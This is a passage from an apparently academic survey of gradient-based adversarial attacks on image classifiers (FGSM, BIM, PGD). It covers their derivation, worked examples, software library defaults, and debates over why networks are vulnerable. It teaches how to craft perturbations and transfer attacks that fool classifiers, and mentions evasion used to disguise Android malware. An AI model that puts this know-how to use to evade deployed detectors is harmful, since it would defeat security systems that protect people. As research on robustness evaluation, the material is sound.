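Finlay and colleagues tested whether the choice of norm matters in practice, where the loss isn't linear. They ran seven attacks on three types of network for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Repeated sign steps were the most effective attack when perturbations were measured by the max norm, and repeated steps along the gradient itself were the most effective under the L2 norm. The ranking was the same for every model and defence they studied.

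Sign steps also have a history in training. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, trace them back to an optimiser from 1993 called RPROP. They also show that Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, reduces to sign steps on the weights once its running averages are switched off. This makes it steepest descent under the max norm, but they doubt that the max norm of a long list of weights means anything for a neural network, and go looking for a better reason why the method works. An attacker doesn't have this problem, because the threat model has already fixed the norm. (Nor is the linear step itself peculiar to attacks, since the Frank-Wolfe method in optimisation also maximises a linear approximation over the permitted set.)

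### The objection that the sign distorts the gradient

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, argue that the sign is a mistake, or at least a costly shortcut. Turning every entry into +1 or −1 throws away the sizes, so the perturbation no longer points along the gradient. They measure the angle θ between the two by

cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂)

For the four weights above, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is 4/(2 × 2.345) = 0.853, so the angle is about 31 degrees. If the entries of a long gradient followed a bell curve centred on zero, the angle would be about 37 degrees. If one entry were far larger than all the others, the angle could be close to 90 degrees.

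The angle between the sign step and the gradient measures how far the sign step is from the best direction under the L2 norm, but the attacker's limit is in the max norm. Cheng and colleagues' simplest replacement rescales the gradient to the same L2 length as the sign step, then clips it to the budget. In the four-input example, the sign step has an L2 length of 0.6. A gradient step of that length would lower the margin by 1.41, compared with 1.2 for the sign step, but it would change the first input by 0.51, which exceeds the budget of 0.3. After clipping, it lowers the margin by 0.984, leaving a margin of 0.016, so the classifier is still right.

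For a linear function, the sign step is already the best point in the box, so rescaling the gradient can at most match it. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, multiplied a normalised gradient by 100 before clipping it, so that most of the entries that mattered hit the limit. On a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, the error rate was 58.9%, compared with 59.1% for FGSM. The scaled gradient changed the images less in L2 terms (4.00% against 4.57%), since FGSM also changes border pixels by the full amount allowed, even though their weights are almost zero. An attacker who wanted to limit L2 distortion would have a reason to prefer the scaled gradient, but lower L2 distortion is no advantage under the threat model here.

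Cheng and colleagues' rescaled gradient improved transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes an adversarial example on one network and uses it against another. They tested many-step attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with a budget of 16 on the 255 scale. When the examples were made on Inception v3 and used against its successor, v4, rescaling the gradient instead of taking its sign raised the success rate from 29.4% to 41.9%, and a variant with a tuned scale reached 48.7%. Against the network whose gradients the attacker used, the basic sign attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time and the rescaled version at least 99.1%, both too close to 100% for the comparison to reveal much.

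These gains are large enough to matter to an attacker who needs transfer. They are consistent with the derivation, which only covers raising the loss of the network that supplied the gradient. A second network has a different loss, so the best step for it may be different. The derivation also covers only a single step. An attack with many small steps has to keep its total change within ε, but the threat model doesn't limit each step separately, so the case for using the sign is weaker there.

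### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

There is one familiar classifier for which FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the max-norm box, however large the budget. Logistic regression for two classes gives the label +1 a probability of σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function. Its cross-entropy loss is softplus(−y(w·x + b)), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z). Softplus always rises as z rises, so making the loss as large as possible is the same as making the margin as small as possible. The margin is a linear function of the input, so its lowest value in the box is ε‖w‖₁ below where it started. The worst-case loss is therefore

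softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

In the four-input example, the loss goes from softplus(−1) = 0.313 to softplus(0.2) = 0.798.

Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula as softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, the term ε‖w‖₁ changes sign, so the attack seems to help the classifier. With a margin of 1 and the same weights and budget, the printed formula gives softplus(−2.2) = 0.105, which is lower than the clean loss. The error probably comes from their remark that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w), which also holds only for y = +1. The error doesn't affect FGSM, which computes the gradient using the true label.

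The corrected formula resembles L1 weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here ‖w‖₁ is inside the softplus, so once the margin is much bigger than ε‖w‖₁, the loss is near zero and the penalty fades, while weight decay would continue to shrink the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the difference in a deeper network too. Their maxout network trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on its first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept its error on the training data above 5%.

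FGSM is no longer exact when there are three or more classes. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to many classes, has a separate weight vector for each class, and usually no single perturbation aligns with all of them. FGSM still moves to the corner of the box given by the sign of the gradient at x, but another corner may increase the loss more.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted both a fast attack and an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier suggestions had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

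The argument starts from a single weighted sum w·x with n inputs. If the average size of a weight is m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the sign step changes the sum by εmn. The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the change in the sum grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 picture with n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the change is

(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

In a linear classifier, that is enough to reverse any decision with a margin below 0.96, even though no input value moves by more than about 3% of its range. With the same m and 150,528 inputs, the change would be about 47.

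The same arithmetic shows why random noise has so little effect. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of the 3,072 values is equally likely to go up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical change in the sum is 0.017, about 55 times smaller than the change from the sign step. Training on random noise also does little to protect against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with a random ±ε added to each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. FGSM still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

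Their main results, from 2014, used MNIST digits and ε = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Classifier | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | 99% (1.6% on clean digits) | not given |
| Softmax regression, ten digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, ten digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network, ten digits | 55.4% | 1.2% |

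The RBF network provides a contrast because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point, which makes it far from linear. When FGSM made it misclassify an input, its confidence was far below its 60.6% average on clean inputs. But it generalises poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, the ones that resisted the attack had high training error.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives two more pieces of evidence that networks behave nearly linearly. First, when one digit was moved along the sign direction by larger and larger amounts, the maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight lines, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide stretches. Second, on digits that both classifiers being compared got wrong, softmax regression, which is linear before its softmax, chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6%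 of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The higher agreement with softmax regression is what one would expect if networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data.

### How well the explanation has held up

The logistic regression result is the most reliable, because FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model. An error rate of 99% means that 99% of the test digits had a margin below 0.25‖w‖₁. This shows that a linear model can be this fragile, but not that all linear models must be, or that the number of inputs is the cause.

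Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenge the dimension argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The change εmn grows with n, but w·x can grow with n too, in which case the attack gains nothing relative to the margin. They trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s at 28 × 28 pixels, then on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which gives about 51 times as many inputs. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 in the small images and 31 in the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases. If the dimension argument fully explained the attack's success, the change per pixel should have been far smaller in the large images.

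They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and give each of the 5,000 pixels on the right about the same weight. If that weight is 1, the weighted sum for a black image is 2,500 away from the boundary. A max-norm attack can change the sum by 5,000ε, so it needs ε = 0.5. At that point the right half is mid-grey, and a person couldn't assign it to either class. The attack adds up thousands of small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe, but the image's distance from the boundary also grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

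This is a strong objection to the idea that high dimension is enough to make a network vulnerable, but the enlarged digits favour the objection. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so the signal was bound to grow with the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard networks with random weights, before any training, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Since the predicted gain from a sign step is ε‖g‖₁, vulnerability grows at the same rate. Going from 3,072 inputs to 150,528 multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and this gain by 7. Dimension therefore seems to matter, at least before training, but less than εmn with a fixed m would imply.

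Even a linear model's vulnerability to FGSM depends heavily on how it is trained. Galloway and colleagues repeated the experiment on 3s and 7s, starting from weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7 and adding L2 weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. At the same ε = 0.25, FGSM caused an error rate of 59% instead of 99%, while the error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Both models were linear and had the same number of inputs, so neither property can explain the 40-point difference. The 59% error rate is still worse than random guessing. It may be partly due to the size of the budget, as Galloway and colleagues consider some of their altered digits ambiguous even to people.

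Tanay and Griffin argue that the linear case may be the wrong model for the panda example. The perturbations that fool a linear digit classifier are visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the one that fooled GoogLeNet was too faint to see and had the pattern of static. They suggest instead that the boundary between classes can lie very close to the data, tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary. The boundary can tilt this way without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. In their experiments on linear classifiers, stronger regularisation reduced the tilt.

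Robust networks appear to be more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity caused adversarial examples. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks are significantly more linear around the data than normally trained ones, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports that less linear classifiers are not more robust. This is consistent with the linear formula, because ε‖g‖₁ is small whenever the gradient is small, however linear the function is. The steepness of the loss seems to predict vulnerability better than its linearity does, and measurements by Finlay and colleagues fit this reading. In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the largest L2 norm of the gradient on any test image was 85, and the median L2 distance to an adversarial example was 0.09. After training on FGSM examples, the figures were 36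 and 0.18. With their strongest combination of defences, they were 9 and 0.56.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) provides the most direct test of linearity. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every region that the straight line from a clean image to its FGSM version passes through. They found many regions, whereas a network that was linear over that distance would have only one. The FGSM line also usually crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. In one set of normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36, although in about a quarter of cases the random line crossed at least as many regions.

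Crossing many regions would not undermine the linear explanation if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was over 250%. They conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false, and their result makes it hard to defend the claim that the gradient stays roughly constant. The result matters less for FGSM as an attack, because FGSM needs only the signs to stay mostly right, and a gradient can grow several times longer without any sign changing. But where signs do change along the way, a single full-size step still uses the old ones, and an attacker can do better by stopping partway to recompute the gradient.

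## One algorithm, three settings: FGSM, BIM and PGD

BIM and PGD use the same steps as FGSM, except that they recompute the gradient many times. One short procedure therefore describes all three attacks, with different settings for each.

### The common procedure

The attacker has a clean input x with true class y, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ₀ in the permitted set S(x), either zero or random.
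2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, x + δₜ.
3. Add α to each coordinate of δₜ where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Clip every coordinate to the budget and to the valid range of input values.
5. Go back to step 2 until K steps are complete.
6. Optionally, restart from a new random δ₀ and keep the best result.

Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y)))

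| Attack | Steps K | Step size α | Start δ₀ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | ε | zero | 1 |
| BIM | many | smaller than ε | zero | 1 |
| PGD | many | smaller than ε | random | 1 or more |

With FGSM's settings, the formula becomes δ₁ = clip(ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))). Clipping only has to enforce the valid range, since one step of ε from zero can't exceed the budget. BIM also starts from zero, but it must also clip to the budget, because ten steps of ε/5 in the same direction would otherwise move a value by 2ε.

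For PGD's random start, the attacker draws each coordinate of δ₀ uniformly between −ε and ε, then clips the perturbed image to the valid range. Each restart draws a new δ₀, so it may return a different image. Unless the network itself behaves randomly, restarting FGSM or BIM is pointless because every run computes the same gradients and returns the same image.

The attacker has to combine restarts image by image. Suppose a test has four images, A to D. The first run fools the network on A and B, and the second on B and C. Accuracy is 50% in each run, so averaging the runs also gives 50%. But the attacker can use whichever result works for each image, so the network withstands every attack only on D, and robust accuracy is 25%. SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a Python library of attacks, selects the strongest adversarial example for each image from several PGD runs in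 the same way.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong class y* replaces the label and reverses the sign:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ − α sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y*)))

Kurakin and colleagues choose the target class y* for their least-likely-class attack once, from the network's output on the clean image, and use the same step size and number of steps as in untargeted BIM. Taking a single step of size ε instead would give targeted FGSM, and adding a random start to the iterative attack would give targeted PGD.

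### Why clipping is an exact projection

The "projected" in PGD refers to a standard operation in constrained optimisation. When a step leaves the permitted set, the algorithm moves to the nearest point inside it, measured by straight-line distance. Finding that point can itself be hard when the set is complicated.

When the permitted set is a box, the nearest permitted point is easy to find. If the step ends at z, the squared distance to a permitted point p is (z₁ − p₁)² + (z₂ − p₂)² + … + (zₙ − pₙ)². Each pᵢ appears in one term and has its own interval, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately. The best pᵢ is zᵢ if zᵢ is inside its interval, and the nearest end of the interval otherwise. Clipping does this with two comparisons per value.

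The attacker can also clip first to the budget and then to the valid range. Both intervals contain the clean value, so they overlap, and the result is the same as clipping once to their intersection.

This shortcut can fail under an L2 limit. Suppose the clean input is (1, 0.5) on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 budget is 0.25, and a step takes the perturbation to (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, so the attacker halves it to (0.15, 0.2). The first input value is already at its maximum, so clipping leaves a perturbation of (0, 0.2). But the nearest permitted perturbation to (0.3, 0.4) is (0, 0.25), so shrinking before clipping leaves a fifth of the budget unused.

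Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the many-step attack by solving FGSM's linear problem again at each new point. The attacker linearises the loss around the current input and looks for the best point that is in the valid range and within a small max-norm distance of that input. As with FGSM, a sign step followed by clipping solves this problem exactly. Chan's version doesn't limit the total distance from the clean input, so after K steps a value could be K times the per-step limit away from where it started. To stay within the budget, the attacker also has to clip around the clean input, as BIM and PGD do.

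Each step is therefore optimal for the linear approximation of the loss at that step, but the full sequence may not be optimal for the real loss, because the best local step can lead towards a worse part of the box.

### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by α = 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 10 steps for a budget of 8, 20 for 16 and 36 for 32. They describe this rule as a heuristic that gives the attack enough steps to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable.

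The rule allows few changes of direction. With a budget of 16, a value needs 16 steps in the same direction to reach its limit, and the attack takes 20. Each step in the opposite direction uses up two of the four spare steps, one for the step itself and one to undo it, so a value can take at most two such steps and still finish at the limit.

If the clean image's pixel values and the budget are whole numbers, steps of 1 keep every intermediate pixel value whole, so an 8-bit file can store the result exactly. A random start usually produces fractional pixel values, which the attacker has to round before saving the image.

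For MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they trained with a budget of 8 and 7 steps of 2, and used 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test. They did not restart PGD during training. They saw no benefit in using several starts per visit to an image, because training returns to each image many times and draws a new random start each time.

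### One example, three results

A loss with two inputs is enough to make the attacks disagree. Let L be the change in the loss from its clean value:

L(δ) = δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂

The budget is 1, so δ can be anywhere in the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. (The numbers are large to keep the arithmetic simple, and the valid range plays no part.) The gradient is (1 − 2δ₂, 0.4 − 2δ₁). If either input is fixed, L is a straight-line function of the other, so its maximum over the square must be at a corner. The values at the corners are:

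| Corner | L |
|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2.6 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (1, 1) | −0.6 |
| (−1, −1) | −3.4 |

At the clean input the gradient is (1, 0.4). Both entries are positive, so FGSM steps to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a rise of 1.4, but L falls to −0.6, which makes the classifier's loss lower than it was on the clean input. The term −2δ₁δ₂ has no effect on the gradient at zero, but at (1, 1) it outweighs the other two terms combined.

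BIM with α = 0.25 begins in the same direction, then turns:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.225 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.6) | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.025 |
| 4 | (1.5, −1.1) | (1, −0.5) | 1.8 |
| 5 | (2, −1.6) | (1, −0.75) | 2.2 |
| 6 | (2.5, −1.6) | (1, −1) | 2.6 |

After one step, the second entry of the gradient is negative, so BIM starts to lower δ₂. Clipping holds δ₁ at 1 from the fifth step on. BIM reaches the best corner in six steps, and further steps would leave it there.

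The steps have to be small for this to work. With α = 1, BIM would move to (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, −1.6), and then step back to (0, 0). It would keep alternating between those two points and return the clean input after any even number of steps.

Suppose PGD draws the random start (−0.5, 0.6), again with α = 0.25. The gradient there is (−0.2, 1.4), so the first step goes to (−0.75, 0.85). The second step, after clipping, goes to (−1, 1). The gradient at that corner is (−1, 2.4), which points out of the square in both coordinates, so every later step is clipped back to the corner. L is 1.4 there, much higher than FGSM's result but well below BIM's.

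With very small steps, PGD ends at (−1, 1) from any start above the line δ₂ = δ₁ + 0.3 and at (1, −1) from any start below it. About 36% of the square lies above the line, so a single run misses the best corner 36% of the time. Five independent runs all miss it only about 0.6% of the time, which is the reason to use restarts. On this loss, a single PGD run is less likely to reach the best corner than BIM, whose starting point happens to lie below the line.

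Dropping the first two terms leaves L(δ) = −2δ₁δ₂ and reverses the comparison. The gradient at zero is now (0, 0), and the sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and BIM never leave the clean input. Yet L reaches 2 at (1, −1) and at (−1, 1). PGD's random start almost certainly has a nonzero gradient. From (0.3, −0.1), PGD with α = 0.25 goes to (0.55, −0.35), (0.8, −0.6), (1, −0.85) and finally (1, −1).

### Names and priority

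The literature uses these names less consistently than the settings table implies. Mądry and colleagues call the many-step version FGSM^k and describe it as "essentially" projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is equivalent to the attacker's goal of raising the loss. Their equation has a sign step and a projection but no random start. They add the random start in their experiments, where they run PGD from many points in the box.

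As printed, the equation also evaluates the gradient at the clean input x at every step, instead of at the current point. Implemented literally with a zero start, it would repeat FGSM's direction K times and, in the example above, end at (1, 1) with L at −0.6. The use of x is almost certainly a misprint, since the purpose of taking several steps is to recompute the gradient.

Later authors often distinguish PGD from BIM by its random start. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) imply it in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, where they describe the MNIST defence by Mądry and colleagues as training on BIM from randomly chosen starting points.

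But the convention isn't universal. Chan uses "PGD" for the iterated sign step without a random start, and mentions random noise as an optional addition. An older documentation page for the attack library Foolbox, *Gradient-based attacks*, gives "Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) (without random start)" as another name for BIM. Another old page lists a Foolbox PGD attack without a random start. In Captum, a PyTorch library, PGD starts from the clean input by default. A paper that reports accuracy "under PGD" may therefore have used what others call BIM, and readers need the settings to tell.

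Textbook PGD is different again. It steps along the gradient itself and then projects:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y))

Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose. Each step changes each pixel value by α brightness levels, whatever the network. With the raw gradient, the size of the change would also depend on how steep the loss is, which varies between networks and between images. The sign step is still a kind of gradient ascent, since it follows the steepest direction under the max norm.

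Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to evade classifiers in a 2013 paper, before Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM, the first of the three attacks. In *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.evasion.c_attack_evasion_pgd*, Biggio, Demontis and Melis describe their projected-gradient attack as a multi-class extension of that work. Their code can also limit the L1 norm of the change, an option they had used to disguise Android malware, where most features are zero and should stay zero.

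The random start was not wholly new either, since Mądry and colleagues mention an existing version of FGSM with a random perturbation.

### How software libraries build the attacks

The TensorFlow version of the CleverHans library implements both BIM and PGD in one class, with an option called rand_init that switches between them. Each iteration calls the library's fast gradient method, using the step size α in place of the budget, and then clips the result. If a user turns off the random start, runs one iteration and sets the step size equal to the budget, the class performs FGSM.

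After clipping to the budget, the code clips to the valid range a second time because, according to a comment, subtracting the clean image and adding it back can introduce small rounding errors. The class does not run with an L1 limit, because the L1 version of the fast gradient step changes only one pixel at a time and would make a poor inner step.

The accompanying report by Papernot and colleagues is less reliable than the code here because it omits the sign from the FGSM formula, giving x + ε∇ₓJ. For the toy classifier with input gradient (−0.867, 0.289, −0.578) and ε = 0.1, that formula would change the second value by only 0.029, whereas FGSM changes it by 0.1. With a gradient entry larger than 1 in magnitude, the change would exceed the budget.

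Foolbox has a separate class for each of the three attacks, but all three accept a random_start option, which is off by default for FGSM and BIM and on for PGD. Turning it on for FGSM gives a one-step attack from a random point, a combination that is not in the settings table.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox implements BIM as a special case of PGD, with a max-norm limit and no random start. Its *art.attacks.evasion* module also includes Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Users can set the number of random starts for Auto-PGD. The default is five, and with zero the attack starts from the original input.

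Default settings vary much more than the algorithm does. The last column of the table below gives how far one value could move if every step went in the same direction, as a multiple of the budget.

| Source of the settings | Budget ε | Step size α | Steps K | Kα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
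| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75 |
| CleverHans, BIM or PGD | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Foolbox, BIM | set by user | ε/5 | 10 | 2 |
| Foolbox, PGD | set by user | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33 |

Foolbox's default step size for PGD is a fixed fraction of the user's chosen budget, taken from the MNIST settings of Mądry and colleagues (a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3). At a budget of 8 on the 255 scale, its PGD takes 40 steps of about 0.27 levels and its BIM takes 10 steps of 1.6. These defaults differ in step size and number of steps as well as the start, so comparing them wouldn't show what the random start contributes. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, allows a fairer comparison because its BIM and PGD have the same defaults (a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255) except for the start.

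The last column matters more for PGD than for BIM. A value that starts unperturbed has to move ε to reach either limit, while one that starts at a random point may have to move up to 2ε. Among values far from the ends of the brightness scale, a total distance of 1.33ε leaves a third starting too low to reach their upper limit, even if every gradient points that way, and another third starting too high to reach their lower one. Taking more steps or larger ones removes the restriction, and Mądry and colleagues also tested their MNIST network with 100 steps.

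Labels are another hidden setting. If the user doesn't supply any, CleverHans and the toolbox's Auto-PGD use the network's own prediction as the label to attack. This matters only when the prediction is wrong, because the attack then pushes the image away from the wrong class, possibly into the right one. A researcher who counts correct answers after the attack would then credit the network with an image it originally got wrong.

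Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library version, the attack used and all its parameter values. They point out that high accuracy on a benchmark may mean either that the model is robust or that the implementation of the attack is weak.

### What the sign does over many steps

The derivation of the sign step leaves open whether an attack with many steps should use the sign each time. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained network, a budget of 8/255 and seven steps. They compared three updates:

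- The sign update is ordinary PGD.
- The raw update steps along the gradient itself and clips after each step, like textbook PGD.
- The unclipped raw update also steps along the gradient, but keeps a running total that may exceed the budget. It clips a copy of that total to compute each gradient, and clips the total itself only at the end.

They tuned the step size separately for each method. For sign updates, they only needed to try values from 0.2 to 2 times the budget. For raw updates, they searched from 1 to 30,000 and beyond, because input gradients are usually tiny. In the two-variable example, raw steps with α = 0.25 also reach (1, −1) in six steps. Multiplying the loss by 0.001 shrinks the first raw change in δ₁ from 0.25 to 0.00025, but the sign update still follows the same path.

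| Update | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Values at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Unclipped raw | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. After seven steps, accuracy under the sign update is 1.35 points lower than under the raw update and 0.31 points higher than under the unclipped one, the latter a difference of 31 images in the 10,000-image test set. The first column is less informative, because the sign update began from a random point and the others from zero. Yang and colleagues also ran each update from both kinds of start. Final accuracies from zero and random starts, respectively, were 43.27% and 43.20% for the sign update, 44.49% and 44.65% for the raw update, and 42.88% and 42.91% for the unclipped one. The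 start changed accuracy by at most 0.16 points and didn't change the ranking.

Results on other networks were similar but not uniform. Yang and colleagues ran seven-step attacks on 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget. The unclipped update was stronger than the sign update in 17 combinations, by at most 1.15 points, and tied with it in the other two. The ordinary raw update was weaker than the sign update in 15 and stronger in 4. Its worst result was on a CIFAR-10 network with a doubled budget of 16/255, where it left 19.11% accuracy, compared with 14.19% for the sign update.

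Yang and colleagues argue that the sign works better than the raw update because it changes the perturbation more. The sign moves a value with a tiny derivative as far as any other, so more of the perturbation's values reach the limit, whereas the raw update leaves many near zero. The researchers support this with a theorem that gives an upper bound on how much the loss of a network with one hidden layer can rise in one step. The bound is higher when the perturbation changes more, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger rise.

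Their own measurements also count against this explanation. At every step from the fourth on, the raw update changed the average value more than the sign update did but reduced accuracy less. The unclipped update was the strongest of the three, although it left far fewer values at the limit than the sign update did. Pushing values to the limit seems to help, but it can't be the whole reason.

Their explanation of the unclipped update is more convincing. Clipping after every step discards part of what the gradients have contributed. Suppose a value has a limit of 8, and two raw steps would move it by +12 and then −6. With clipping after each step, it goes to 8 and then to 2. Without clipping, it goes to 12 and then to 6, because the first step keeps its full effect. The sign update loses less to clipping because it has already discarded the sizes of the gradients.

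As Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 5 to 20, the gap between the sign and the unclipped update narrowed, while the ordinary raw update still performed worse. An attacker who can run only a few steps might gain a little by dropping the sign, if they also stop clipping the running total. With more steps, dropping the sign gains little, and keeping it makes the step size easy to set, which is why Mądry and colleagues chose it.

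## How close the attacks come to the worst case

Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples in S(x). Suppose a network misclassifies 400 of 1,000 test images under an attack, and the attack misses adversarial examples for another 50. The measured robust accuracy is 60%, but the true robust accuracy is 55%. More steps, more restarts or a second attack could bring the measurement closer to 55%, but a researcher who knows only the 60% figure can't tell how much it overstates the true accuracy.

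RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists a CIFAR-10 network trained without a defense at 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy can't go below zero, so 0.0% is also the network's true worst-case accuracy. The measured accuracy may be higher than the worst case only when a network still classifies some attacked images correctly.

### More steps and more starts

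Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with more and more computation, at a budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

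FGSM, which uses one gradient, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The strongest attack used 2,000 gradients and lowered it by 9.5, so FGSM found about a third as many failures. Accuracy had not clearly levelled off at 2,000 gradients, since it was 1.1 points lower than at 800.

Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The drop under FGSM was three quarters of the drop under 20-step PGD, the strongest of these attacks. They report that other settings did not lower accuracy much further.

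### The universal-adversary conjecture

The loss inside the box can have many local maxima, and PGD may stop at a poor one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random points in the box, until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

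The runs did not all end at the same point. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be, which is an L2 distance of roughly 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height.

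From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss will find much higher maxima. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. PGD reaches nearly the same loss from almost any starting point.
2. Much higher maxima therefore either don't exist or are very hard to reach by following gradients.
3. Other gradient-based attacks climb the same loss, so they won't do much better than PGD.
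4. A network trained to resist PGD will therefore resist all gradient-based attacks.

The 100,000 starts are direct evidence for the first claim, but only for ten images, and they support the second claim less firmly. If the starting points that lead to a much higher maximum filled 1/33,000 of the box, 100,000 random starts would all miss them only about 5% of the time, so those points probably fill less of the box than that. They could still occupy a region almost as wide as the box in every dimension, because in 3,072 dimensions a box with sides 99.6% as long as the original has less than 1/200,000 of its volume. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss may exist.

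"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests its claim about other attacks by running PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares logits directly. This attack left accuracy at 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, no better than PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Transfer attacks were weaker still. All these results come from networks trained on PGD examples, which matters for the last step of the argument because a network can resist PGD for other reasons.

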